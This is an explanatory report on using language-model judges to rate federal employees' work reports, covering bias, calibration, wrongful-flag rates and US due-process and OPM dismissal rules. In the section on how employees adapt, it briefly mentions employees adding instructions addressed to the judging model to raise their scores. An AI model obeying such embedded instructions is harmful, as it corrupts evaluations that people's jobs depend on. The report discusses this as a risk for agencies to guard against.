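A model's general views about work are a weak guide to how it will score an employee's report. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about work, and reversed each statement to separate real preferences from a habit of agreeing. All ten favoured the view that candidates with employment gaps are equally capable. A model could endorse that view and still give a low score to a report that has only two bullets because the employee was on leave. To test for this, a tester could take full weekly reports, delete the work from two days, and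 add a line about leave to half of the shortened copies. If the judge scores work per day available, the copies that mention leave should get about the same score as the full reports.

### Preference for machine-written text and for trust in AI

Employees can now have a language model write their reports, and a model judge may prefer the result. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models write their own versions. Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after Xu and colleagues controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in business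 fields such as sales and accounting.

The main difficulty in these studies is telling a bias towards machine style from a fair response to clearer writing. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of written feedback, reports that a model rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and rated its own feedback higher than they did. This suggests self-preference, though a difference between two sets of raters doesn't show which is right. Xu and colleagues' controls make their case stronger. They also found that telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or letting smaller models vote alongside it, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. An agency could try both methods, but neither eliminated the preference.

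Models may also respond to what people write about AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one neutrally mentioned using it, one stressed checking its output and keeping decisions with people, and one didn't mention it. Seven models compared versions of the same résumé, with each pair shown in both orders. The score for each comparison was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

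All seven models ranked the sceptical version last. It trailed the neutral version by margins ranging from 16 points with Claude 3 Haiku to 81 with Gemini 3 Flash, and it trailed the version that did not mention AI by 6 to 62 points. The openly trusting version did not consistently beat the neutral one. GPT-4o preferred the trusting version by 37 points, but Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral one by 34.

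These large numbers come from choices between nearly identical résumés, where a small preference can decide almost every case. Mao and colleagues report that the effect was limited compared with real differences in qualifications. It could still matter for a work report. The dam engineer might write "checked the AI system's seepage forecast by hand and corrected it". That would describe a good week's work, and an agency should make sure its judge doesn't treat it as resistance to efficiency.

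### How employees adapt

Once employees know that a model judges their reports, they have good reason to write what it will rate highly. They can copy phrases from their performance standards, list one task as three, have a chatbot polish their bullet points, or add an instruction addressed to the model. The reports will then differ from those in the validation study, even if the model is the same.

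A simple calculation shows how this can make a validation out of date. Suppose that a score is the sum of the quality of the work, random error and a bonus for writing to suit the judge, and that the three are unrelated. If the quality of the work has a variance of 1, then

correlation between score and work = 1 / √(1 + variance of error + variance of bonus)

With an error variance of 0.5, the correlation is 0.82 when no employees write for the judge. If employees start doing so, some much more skilfully than others, and the variance of the bonus this adds to their scores reaches 1.5, the correlation falls to 0.58. Both variances are invented, but the correlation would fall with other values too.

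If everyone gained the same bonus, the correlation would stay at 0.82, but a cut-off chosen before the change would flag fewer people. In practice, some employees won't adapt. They may not know how, object to it, or handle confidential material that they can't paste into a chatbot. As their colleagues' scores rise, these employees will move towards the bottom of the ranking without doing their jobs any worse.

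Adapting reports to suit the model can also be useful, because a report that follows the standards for the position and gives case numbers is easier to check than a vague one. The agency benefits only if somebody checks, since otherwise a report with invented case numbers scores as well as one with real ones.

Keeping the prompt secret would delay these changes, but employees could still learn from one another which reports score well, and secrecy would make scores harder to contest. A better safeguard, once employees know about the judge, is to have experts rate a new random sample of reports against the underlying work every few months. If the judge's average scores have risen but the experts' ratings have not, the agency should stop relying on the original validation.

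## Checking the model's confidence and counting wrongful flags

Even an accurate and fair judge will get some reports wrong. Officials need to know which verdicts are doubtful and how many adequate employees the judge will flag across an agency. A model can attach a confidence figure to each verdict, but the figure is useful only if it matches how often verdicts with that figure are right.

### Scoring confidence on ten reports

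Suppose three judges each decide whether ten work reports mention a task that a written standard requires. Experts check the verdicts and find that every judge got seven right. The judges differ only in the confidence they attached to their verdicts.

| Judge | Confidence and results | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five verdicts, all right; 50% on five, two right | 0.10 | 0.13 |
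| B | 70% on all ten, seven right | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 90% on all ten, seven right | 0.20 | 0.25 |

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester groups the verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of verdicts and n_b is the number in group b. Judge A's confidence differed from its accuracy by 10 points in both of its groups. Judge B has a perfect score because its confidence was 70% and 70% of its verdicts were right.

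Judge A is still the most useful of the three. An official could accept its five confident verdicts and recheck the others, but couldn't use Judge B's figures to locate its three mistakes. ECE doesn't measure how well a judge separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. It also depends on how the tester groups the verdicts. If all of Judge A's verdicts were in one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 70%, and the ECE would fall to zero.

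The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. The score's weakness, according to *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025), is that it combines calibration with the ability to separate cases, so a bad score doesn't show which one needs improvement.

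Brier scores can also look very good when the condition being predicted is rare. If 2% of staff do unacceptable work, a model that gives everyone a 2% chance of being among them scores 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02², or about 0.02, without identifying anybody. An agency should compare a judge's Brier score with the score from that blanket guess, and report ECE as well.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

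The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. A tester can also run the prompt several times and count how often the majority verdict appears, or use the probabilities that the model computed for the possible verdicts. If the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" are l₁ and l₂, then

p(yes) = e^l₁ / (e^l₁ + e^l₂)

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly on another. Repeated runs are a flawed measure of confidence, because a judge that makes the same mistake in all ten runs will look certain. The computed probabilities are becoming hard to get. According to Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

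Tian and colleagues compared the methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for four of their 14 judges.

| Judge | Stated percentage | Ten repeated runs | Computed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.0 | 34.5 | Not available |
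| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 14.4 | Not available |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |

No method was best for every judge. GPT-4o did badly on all three, and its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. But the test was unusually hard, so the sizes of these errors are a poor guide to errors on easier tasks. Mistral-Nemo, a small model, chose correctly between two answers only 20% of the time.

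Hsiao tested models' stated confidence in deciding whether a source document supports a text, a task closer to checking a work report. With plain instructions, five newer flagship models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had calibration errors of 9% to 13%. The older GPT-4o had an error of 8%, far lower than its error on JudgeBench.

Hsiao added a warning that the model had been "consistently overconfident" in the past, which cut the newer models' error by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Telling the model to argue both sides before deciding made almost no difference to calibration on its own. The warning contains no information about any particular report, so it probably lowers the model's confidence on every report and could increase the error of an underconfident model.

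ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and claiming 25% confidence. Some questions were about things no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models generally gave about 25% confidence on these, which is correct for a guess. This is encouraging for work reports, which also leave out facts the judge can't know, but a vague bullet point doesn't make it obvious that information is missing, whereas these questions did.

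Most of the confidence figures models state are near the top of the scale. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that the median model stated 90% confidence or more on 93% of questions from a standard knowledge test. If an agency sent only verdicts below 50% to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see almost none. Between 90% and 95%, however, the figures did divide most models' answers into useful groups.

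*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six labs gave 72% of their wrong answers (120 of 167) with a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. A reviewer who checked only answers with confidence below 80 would therefore have missed most of the mistakes. The figure doesn't mean that 72% of confident answers were wrong.

### Whether calibration carries over to another task

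An agency can try to correct a judge's stated confidence by recalibrating it. The agency collects verdicts that experts have checked and fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. If verdicts stated with 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the curve converts 95% to 80%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such a curve still works on a different task. Eight small models judged answers in eight areas, including mathematics, summarising and computer code. A curve fitted on one task with Platt scaling, a common method, made the Brier score worse on another task in 34% of cases. Fitting the curve on just 16 checked answers from the new task reduced this to 12%. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, made the score worse in 13% of cases when fitted on another task and 9% when fitted on the new one.

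The models and samples were small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading model tested, showed the same pattern with Platt scaling. A vendor's calibration on essays or customer complaints is therefore weak evidence that its model will be calibrated on work reports, and a calibration curve fitted to benefits examiners' reports may fail on engineers' reports.

Recalibration also can't improve a ranking if the curve always rises, because it changes the figures but leaves every employee in the same order. A judge that scores good writing as good work will still do so.

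### Counting wrongful flags

Suppose an agency has 100,000 employees and 2% of them, or 2,000 people, do unacceptable work. A language model judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 1,800 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so only about 27% of the flags are right.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of unacceptable performers the judge catches and f is the share of adequate employees it wrongly flags.

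| Base rate | Adequate staff wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 270 | 4,985 | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |

These illustrative inputs don't describe any real judge. The last row assumes a better judge as well as a stricter cut-off, because a stricter cut-off alone would normally catch fewer of the 2,000.

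Like raw agreement, overall accuracy is misleading when the condition is rare. The judge in the first row classifies 95% of employees correctly, but a judge that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

The flags could still help a supervisor decide where to look first, since a flagged employee in the first row is about 13 times as likely as a random colleague to be doing unacceptable work. A second check could help much more. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and its mistakes were independent, 1,620 correct flags and only 245 wrongful ones would remain. A second model reading the same report is unlikely to be fully independent, since models tend to share mistakes. Comparing the report with case files or an inspection log would be a more independent check.

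### How many employees perform poorly

The result depends heavily on the base rate of poor performance, which nobody knows. In a March 2026 interview, Federal News Network's *OPM’s Kupor defends Schedule Policy/Career, as finalization nears*, OPM director Kupor cited 2013 data from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In that data, only about 0.3% of federal employees were rated below expectations. Kupor took this as a sign of inflated ratings rather than an excellent workforce, and said he had "a hard time believing" that it reflected how well the organisation performed.

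Managers have incentives to rate generously, so inflated ratings are plausible. Kupor wants to make it easier to remove poor performers, which gives him a reason to think there are many, but he could still be right. However, agencies screen applicants and can let weak recruits go during probation, so the true rate of poor performers could be low.

In newer ratings, the base rate still depends on which scores count as poor. Kupor reports that 0.49% of OPM's staff received a 1 out of 5 in 2025 and 1.29% received a 2. The base rate is therefore about 0.5% if only a 1 counts as poor, and 1.8% if a 2 counts as well. For the judge in the first row of the table, counting 2s raises the share of correct flags from about 8% to 25%. Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025) reports that less than 1% of senior executives across the government were rated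 below "fully successful" in 2023.

Ratings can also be too low. Wagner (2026), in *‘It’s The Price is Right’*, reports a whistleblower's account that US Citizenship and Immigration Services lowered employees' ratings to fit a forced distribution, which fixes the share of staff at each rating level. If the account is accurate, the agency's rating records partly reflect the shares it chose.

An agency can't work out the base rate from the judge's flags either, unless it knows the judge's error rates very precisely. The judge flags 6.7% of staff when the base rate is 2%, and 5.3% when it is 0.3%. If an agency saw 6.7% and believed that the judge wrongly flagged 5% of adequate employees, it would estimate a base rate of 2%. If the judge actually wrongly flagged 6%, the base rate would be only about 0.8%. A better estimate would come from experts who examined the work of a random sample of employees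 without seeing their ratings. Even then, the estimate would depend on how the experts distinguished weak work from unacceptable work.

### Recalibrating to supervisors' ratings

The same uncertainty affects recalibration. Supervisors' ratings are the cheapest labels an agency has, so it might fit the judge's confidence to them. The corrected figure would then show how likely a supervisor is to give the employee a low rating, which is not the same as how likely the work is to be unacceptable:

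chance of a low rating = p × d + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the chance that the work is unacceptable, d is the share of unacceptable performers whom supervisors rate low, and w is the share of adequate employees whom supervisors wrongly rate low. If d is 30% and w is 1%, the recalibrated figure for a group of employees with a 50% chance of doing unacceptable work would be about 16%.

More ratings would make the 16% more precise without moving it towards 50%. If the agency then checked the judge against further ratings from the same supervisors, the ECE would be close to zero and the judge would look well calibrated. Recalibration would also preserve any bias that the supervisors and the judge share, such as a preference for polished writing.

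Experts who re-examine the work would give better labels, but an agency would need far more labels than the 16 that Afrin and Shihab used. If 2% of employees were unacceptable performers, a random sample of 16 employees would include none of them 72% of the time.

### Choosing a threshold

An agency also has to decide how confident the judge must be before anyone acts. This depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let W be the cost of dismissing an adequate employee and M the cost of keeping an unacceptable one. If p is the chance that an employee's work is unacceptable, dismissal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and keeping the employee has an expected cost of p × M. Dismissal costs less only when

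p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful dismissal is nine times as bad as a missed poor performer, the threshold is 90%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. The ratio is a value judgment that officials have to make and defend, and data about the model can't determine it.

The threshold can be lower when the action is less drastic. If a flag only leads a supervisor to spend an hour looking at someone's work, and missing a problem is four times as bad as wasting that hour, the threshold is 20%. The average flag in the first row of the table has a 27% chance of being right, so it would justify the hour but not a dismissal.

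The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose officials set the threshold at 90%, but only 75% of the employees to whom the judge gives a 90% chance of being unacceptable really are. If the officials act on those cases, they unintentionally treat a wrongful dismissal as only three times as bad as a missed poor performer.

A confidence threshold also needs checking after every recalibration. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the judges accepted answers at a confidence of 50% or more and otherwise abstained. Recalibration pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

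A quota overrides the threshold. If an agency must remove 5% of its 100,000 employees for poor performance and only 2% are unacceptable, even a perfect judge would put 3,000 adequate people on the list. If only 0.3% were unacceptable, it would put 4,700 there. The judge would still produce a ranking, but the last people added might look much like those just above the cut-off. The 2026 federal rule doesn't go this far, since it allows quotas only for the top two rating levels, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*.

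### Letting the judge abstain

Models differ greatly in how readily they abstain when a prompt lets them answer "cannot tell". Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions from many fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is over half of the 21% it didn't get right. The most accurate model is therefore not the one most likely to abstain when it would otherwise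 be wrong. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly found that higher accuracy in older models didn't lead to better abstention on unanswerable questions.

This is only indirect evidence about work reports. According to the original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the test measures what a model can recall without search tools or supplied documents. A model judging a work report is given the text and has to decide whether it contains enough information for a verdict, often with no agreed answer to check against. A model that rarely guesses about history might still read too much into "worked with the team on the new emergency plan". An agency could test this directly by removing key details from some reports and counting how often the model still gives a verdict.

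Letting a model abstain when it is unsure makes its remaining verdicts more accurate but leaves more cases for people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method in which a model judges a case only when it is confident enough to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with human labels. Other cases go to a stronger model. On one set of chatbot conversations, the method guaranteed over 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of cases. If supervisors provided the labels, the guarantee would cover agreement with their judgments, including the mistaken ones.

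Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, show that a stricter limit on wrong verdicts can sharply reduce the share of answers a model can judge. They had small models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct, and used checked examples to set the confidence needed for a verdict. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, one judge could rule on 86% of answers with a limit of 20% wrong verdicts, 26% with a limit of 10%, and only 2% with a limit of 5%. On an easier set of questions, the same judge could rule on 78% at the 10% limit. A stronger judge would probably rule on more.

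That judge could rule on 86% of the HotpotQA answers at the 20% limit when it could search the web in doubtful cases, compared with only 35% without search. A judge of work reports could similarly check the inspection log before declining to rule. Search sometimes made the judges less certain, which is also useful because a log that contradicts the report should lower confidence.

This method limits the error rate for all verdicts together, which is a serious problem when few employees are unacceptable. The judge in the first row of the wrongful-flags table is wrong about only 5.1% of employees, so it would meet a 10% limit without abstaining, even though 73% of its flags are wrong. An agency would have to set a separate limit for flags and check it on employees the judge had flagged.

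## What the law requires before a public employee is dismissed

A model judge's flag is only an allegation, however carefully the agency has calibrated the judge and chosen the threshold. The steps the agency must take before acting on it depend on whether the employee has a legal claim to the job, and on whether the agency's reason is poor work, misconduct or no further need for the post.

### Who has a protected interest in the job

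The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's property without due process of law, and a job can count as property. The test for when it does comes from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract, which the university declined to renew without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that the university didn't owe him a reason. Roth needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to the job from a source such as a statute or a contract, not just a desire or expectation to keep it, and his contract gave him no right to the job after it expired.

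For most federal employees, the claim comes from a statute. OPM's 2026 rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, describes a 1912 act that allowed removal only for cause, with written reasons and a chance to respond. The commission that then ran the civil service said one aim was to "prevent removals upon secret charges". The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 still allows removal "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". Employees in the competitive service, the ordinary career track, generally gain this protection after a year, when probation ends. Those in the excepted service, which hires under separate rules, generally gain it after one or two years.

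The Supreme Court clarified what the protection brings in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). A school board had hired James Loudermill as a security guard after he stated on his application that he had no felony conviction. When the board discovered a conviction for grand larceny, it dismissed him for dishonesty without letting him respond. Loudermill said he had thought the conviction was for a lesser offence, an explanation the board could have heard by asking him.

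The Court held that an employee with a protected interest must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and a chance to reply before losing the job. Justice White called this hearing "an initial check against mistaken decisions". It need only establish reasonable grounds to believe that the charges are true and support dismissal, because a fuller hearing can follow.

Even this minimum requires more than a score. If an agency told the dam engineer only that a model had rated the reports 2 out of 5, the engineer would have no specific charge to answer. The engineer could answer a charge of missing a crack in a particular gate on a particular day by producing the inspection photographs.

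### Where an error rate enters the due process test

To decide how much process is due, courts weigh three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

- the private interest at stake, here a person's livelihood
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

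A model's error rate belongs to the second factor. Courts weigh the factors without calculating, but a rough version of the comparison is

wrongful dismissals prevented × harm of each > cost of the safeguard

The judge in the earlier example flagged 1,800 unacceptable performers and 4,900 adequate employees in an agency of 100,000. Suppose the agency plans to dismiss everyone flagged, and that a chance to reply would clear 80% of the wrongly flagged employees and, by mistake, 10% of the others. Replies would prevent 3,920 wrongful dismissals. If officials spent five hours on each of the 6,700 replies, they would spend about 8.5 hours for each wrongful dismissal prevented, which is very little compared with the loss of a job.

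The agency would still dismiss 980 adequate employees, or 38% of those it dismissed. Employees could therefore argue for a further safeguard, such as having an expert inspect their work.

The same calculation favours the agency if the judge is much better and wrongly flags only 0.1% of adequate staff. Replies would then prevent about 78 wrongful dismissals, at roughly 121 hours for each one prevented. That would weaken the case for elaborate extra procedures, but notice and a chance to reply would still be needed. In *Loudermill*, the Supreme Court weighed similar considerations and required both for tenured public employees generally.

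The choice of error rate also matters. In *Mathews*, which concerned disability benefits, the parties' figures for how often officials reversed their decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. The higher figure covered only decisions appealed past an early review. The Court thought all denials should count, and warned that statistics alone rarely show whether a procedure is fair. The closest equivalent for the model judge is the share of flagged employees who do adequate work, which is 73%. Most of the employees counted in the judge's 5.1% error rate across all staff, which an agency might prefer to cite, were never at risk of dismissal.

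The Court ruled against Eldridge and allowed the government to stop his benefits before a full hearing, partly because such decisions usually rest on standard reports by medical specialists who have examined the patients. A model that reads five bullets has not examined any of the work, though an agency could argue that the model's scores are just as standardised.

### Two routes for removing an individual

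Federal agencies can remove an employee under either of two chapters of Title 5, the part of federal law that covers government employees. Chapter 43 covers unacceptable performance, and Chapter 75 covers adverse actions for cause, usually misconduct, though agencies can also use it for poor performance. Employees can normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency, and then to the Federal Circuit, an appeals court.

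| Requirement | Chapter 43 | Chapter 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Unacceptable performance in at least one critical element of the job | A cause connected with the efficiency of the service |
| Before the notice | Written standards that the employee knew about, and a chance to improve | No formal chance to improve |
| Notice | 30 days, with specific instances of poor performance and the critical elements they concern | Normally 30 days, with specific reasons |
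| Reply | Oral and written, with a representative | The same, with at least seven days to prepare |
| Decision | In writing, normally with the agreement of someone senior to the official who proposed removal | In writing, with specific reasons |
| Proof on appeal | Substantial evidence | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Penalty | The MSPB can't reduce it | The agency weighs the Douglas factors, and the MSPB can reduce the penalty |

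Substantial evidence is what a reasonable person might accept as adequate, even if other reasonable people would disagree. Preponderance of the evidence means the charge is more likely true than not. The Douglas factors are 12 considerations from a 1981 Merit Systems Protection Board decision. They include the seriousness of the offence, the employee's past record, the treatment of colleagues who did the same thing, the prospects for rehabilitation and whether a lighter penalty would be enough.

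An agency that uses a language model to judge employees would need less proof to dismiss them under Chapter 43, but its performance standards must, as far as feasible, permit accurate evaluation on objective criteria. "Is this work mission-critical?" doesn't meet that requirement because it concerns whether the job is needed. The agency also has to tell employees the standards in advance, so it can't collect a year of reports and then write a prompt that judges them by a new criterion.

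The narrow prompt proposed earlier fits Chapter 43 better because it compares a report with each written standard, but the model's answers show only what the employee reported. The notice has to identify instances of unacceptable work, and a task's absence from a report doesn't show that the employee failed at it.

Suppose the agency uses scores to measure progress while an employee has a chance to improve. If it switched to a harsher version of the model during that period, the employee could improve and still appear to get worse. The agency would have to keep the same model and prompt throughout, or rescore the old reports with the new version.

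A flag doesn't satisfy the preponderance standard by itself, even when more than half of flagged employees did unacceptable work. In the best row of the wrongful-flags table, 65% did, but that figure describes the group. The other 35 of every 100 would have exactly the same evidence against them while doing adequate work. Chapter 75 also requires specific reasons, and belonging to a group in which most people perform badly isn't one, because it doesn't show what the employee did. Case files or a re-inspection could provide a specific reason.

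### Reduction in force

An agency that no longer needs a post uses a reduction in force, which requires a reason such as lack of work, shortage of funds or reorganisation. OPM's new rules apply to notices issued from 2 September 2026. According to *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), the agency first defines a competitive area, such as an office or region, and groups interchangeable jobs within it into competitive levels. It then ranks the employees in each affected level and releases those with the lowest standing.

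Performance now counts for much more in that ranking. Each of an employee's three most recent ratings from the past four years earns 7 points if it is a 5, 5 points if it is a 4, 3 points if it is a 3 and no points if it is lower. Veterans who qualify for preference get 3 or 5 extra points. The type of tenure and length of service only break ties, whereas tenure came first under the earlier rules.

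Suppose the dam engineer has ratings of 4, 4 and 3, worth 13 points. A colleague with ratings of 4, 3 and 3 has 11 points, plus 3 as a veteran, which makes 14. If the agency abolishes one of their two posts, it releases the engineer. If the engineer's 3 had been a 4, the engineer would have 15 points and keep the job. A model that helped a supervisor choose that rating could determine who loses a job years later, in a procedure that isn't supposed to be about performance.

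The released employee gets at least 60 days' notice, or 30 if OPM approves a shorter period. In the notice, the agency gives the employee's ratings and relative standing and explains how it determined them. The employee may also inspect the completed records the agency used, including the ranking. Those records would show the rating of 3, but they might not show that a model had suggested it.

Some released employees in the competitive service have a right to a post held by someone with lower standing, if they qualify for it. The agency generally has to check their qualifications with an assessment based on a job analysis. It can't rely mainly on an automated self-assessment.

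The rules are much less strict about whether the agency needs the post. They forbid agencies from taking politically motivated or pretextual actions and from drawing competitive areas to target particular people, but they set no test of a job's value. A label such as "not mission-critical" that influences which posts are cut could therefore face less legal scrutiny than a score used to remove an individual.

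A list of named people to "keep or cut" would be harder to defend. Agencies must define competitive levels from position descriptions and other official records, not from the personal qualifications of the people in the jobs, and then follow the ranking. If officials chose the people first and invented a reorganisation afterwards, the action would be pretextual. The main exception is that an agency doesn't have to rank anyone if it abolishes every post in a competitive area within 180 days, because no posts remain to compete for.

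### A score that the employee never saw

*Stone v. FDIC* (1999) is the most important precedent for an agency that wants to withhold a model's scores from an employee. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, removed an employee named Stone under Chapter 75. When Stone requested documents for his appeal, he discovered that the deciding official had received a memorandum that Stone had never seen. Under FDIC instructions, conversations with others "must not involve the introduction of new information about the case". The Federal Circuit held that giving the deciding official new and material information without telling the employee violates due process.

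A separate opinion in the Federal Circuit's *Freeman v. Department of the Navy* lists the three questions the court considers: whether the information was new or repeated what was already in the file, whether the employee knew of it and had a chance to respond, and whether the communication was likely to put undue pressure on the official to decide a particular way. In *Hull* (2010), the Federal Circuit stressed that not every undisclosed communication breaks the rule.

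When one does, the agency can't save the removal by showing that the result would have been the same. In the Federal Circuit's *Kelly v. Department of Agriculture*, the deciding official had spoken with two people who made negative comments about the employee. The employee learned of the conversations only from the decision letter, three weeks later. The MSPB called them harmless because it found they had not determined the outcome, but the court rejected that test. The rule also covers the choice of penalty. In *Ward v. United States Postal Service*, Prost (2011) applied it to alleged past misconduct that the notice of removal had left out.

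None of these cases concerned a language model, so applying them to an undisclosed score is an inference. Suppose the personnel office sends the official deciding the dam engineer's case a model's score of 2 out of 5, with a remark that the work shows "limited initiative", and nobody tells the engineer.

The agency's best argument is that the score isn't new, because the engineer's own report was the model's only information about the work. But an assessment of facts the official already knew can still be new to the official. The official might have concluded from the five bullets that the engineer was busy, and the score could change that conclusion.

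A case about medical advice supports this view. An Air Force official consulted family members about a medical question while deciding whether to remove a firefighter. According to FedManager's *Federal Circuit Deems Family Medical Opinion Unlawful in Removal Case*, the firefighter appealed, arguing that these consultations had denied him due process. The Federal Circuit (2022) agreed. The relatives contributed an outside opinion, and a model contributes something similar when it applies general knowledge to an employee's bullets. The comparison is imperfect because the relatives were people, and a court might treat software more like a reference book.

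The engineer had no chance to respond to the score. Whether the score put pressure on the official would depend on how it reached them. A list from the agency's leadership with the engineer's name under "cut" would exert more pressure than a score the official had requested out of curiosity.

*Stone* would therefore probably apply if someone else sent the official deciding on removal an adverse score that mattered to the decision. It is less certain to apply if the official, acting alone, pasted the report into a chatbot, because the agency could argue that this was part of the official's own thinking. It probably wouldn't apply if a supervisor used the score only to decide whose files to check, found independent evidence of poor work and never passed the score on. A wrongly flagged employee could still suffer from the extra scrutiny, but the official would not have relied on anything hidden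 from the employee.

Disclosure is the obvious remedy and takes little work. The agency could attach the score, the prompt and the evaluated text to the notice of proposed removal. An agency may prefer not to mention the score because it would then have to defend it against the employee's reply.

### The new rules on performance ratings

On 6 August 2026, OPM changed the appraisal system that supplies much of the evidence for dismissals. *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate* (Kupor, 2026) lists the main changes. OPM may now require agencies to follow a set distribution of ratings, employees can no longer challenge ratings through union grievance procedures, and a senior official no longer has to review a rating of 1, the lowest. The rule also abolishes the rating of 2, starting with the 2027 appraisal year.

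OPM first used its new power in September, when it capped high ratings at 40% of employees. It called the limit "a ceiling, not a target", according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). OPM says it intends to limit only ratings of 4 and 5, but the regulation allows a distribution of "some or all rating levels". OPM could therefore set a quota for low ratings without writing a new rule, although it has said there is no such quota.

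OPM's *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), the proposal that preceded the final rule, makes the case for the change. Under five-level systems, 64.4% of staff received a 4 or 5 in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and 0.5% received less than a 3. In a 2024 survey, 47% of federal employees agreed that their unit meaningfully recognised differences in performance. OPM concludes that the old ratings did not meet the legal requirement for accurate evaluation.

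The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) and other unions base their objection on the same requirement. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that a forced distribution compares employees with one another, while the law calls for objective criteria. The manager of a small team with only excellent staff would have to mark some of them down. The unions also say that OPM didn't seriously consider whether the high ratings were deserved.

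OPM's figures make rating inflation likely, but they don't show that 40% is the right share. A cap makes ratings more accurate only if no more than 40% of employees deserve a 4 or 5. OPM also contrasts the high ratings with low public trust in government, which is weak evidence because people distrust governments for many reasons besides staff performance. If supervisors' views didn't change, the cap would move about 24 of every 100 employees from a high rating to a 3. Someone who dropped from a 4 to a 3 would lose 2 points in a later reduction in force.

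Agencies also set ratings differently now. OPM's *Changes to Performance Management* explains the process to employees. Each employee drafts a self-assessment, and the supervisor gives a preliminary rating and ranks the group. A panel of senior staff then compares groups and assigns the final rating within the agency's caps. OPM calls this step "calibration", which is unrelated to the calibration of a model's confidence. OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) says the step "does not replace supervisor judgment", but the panel can overrule the supervisor because it assigns the final rating.

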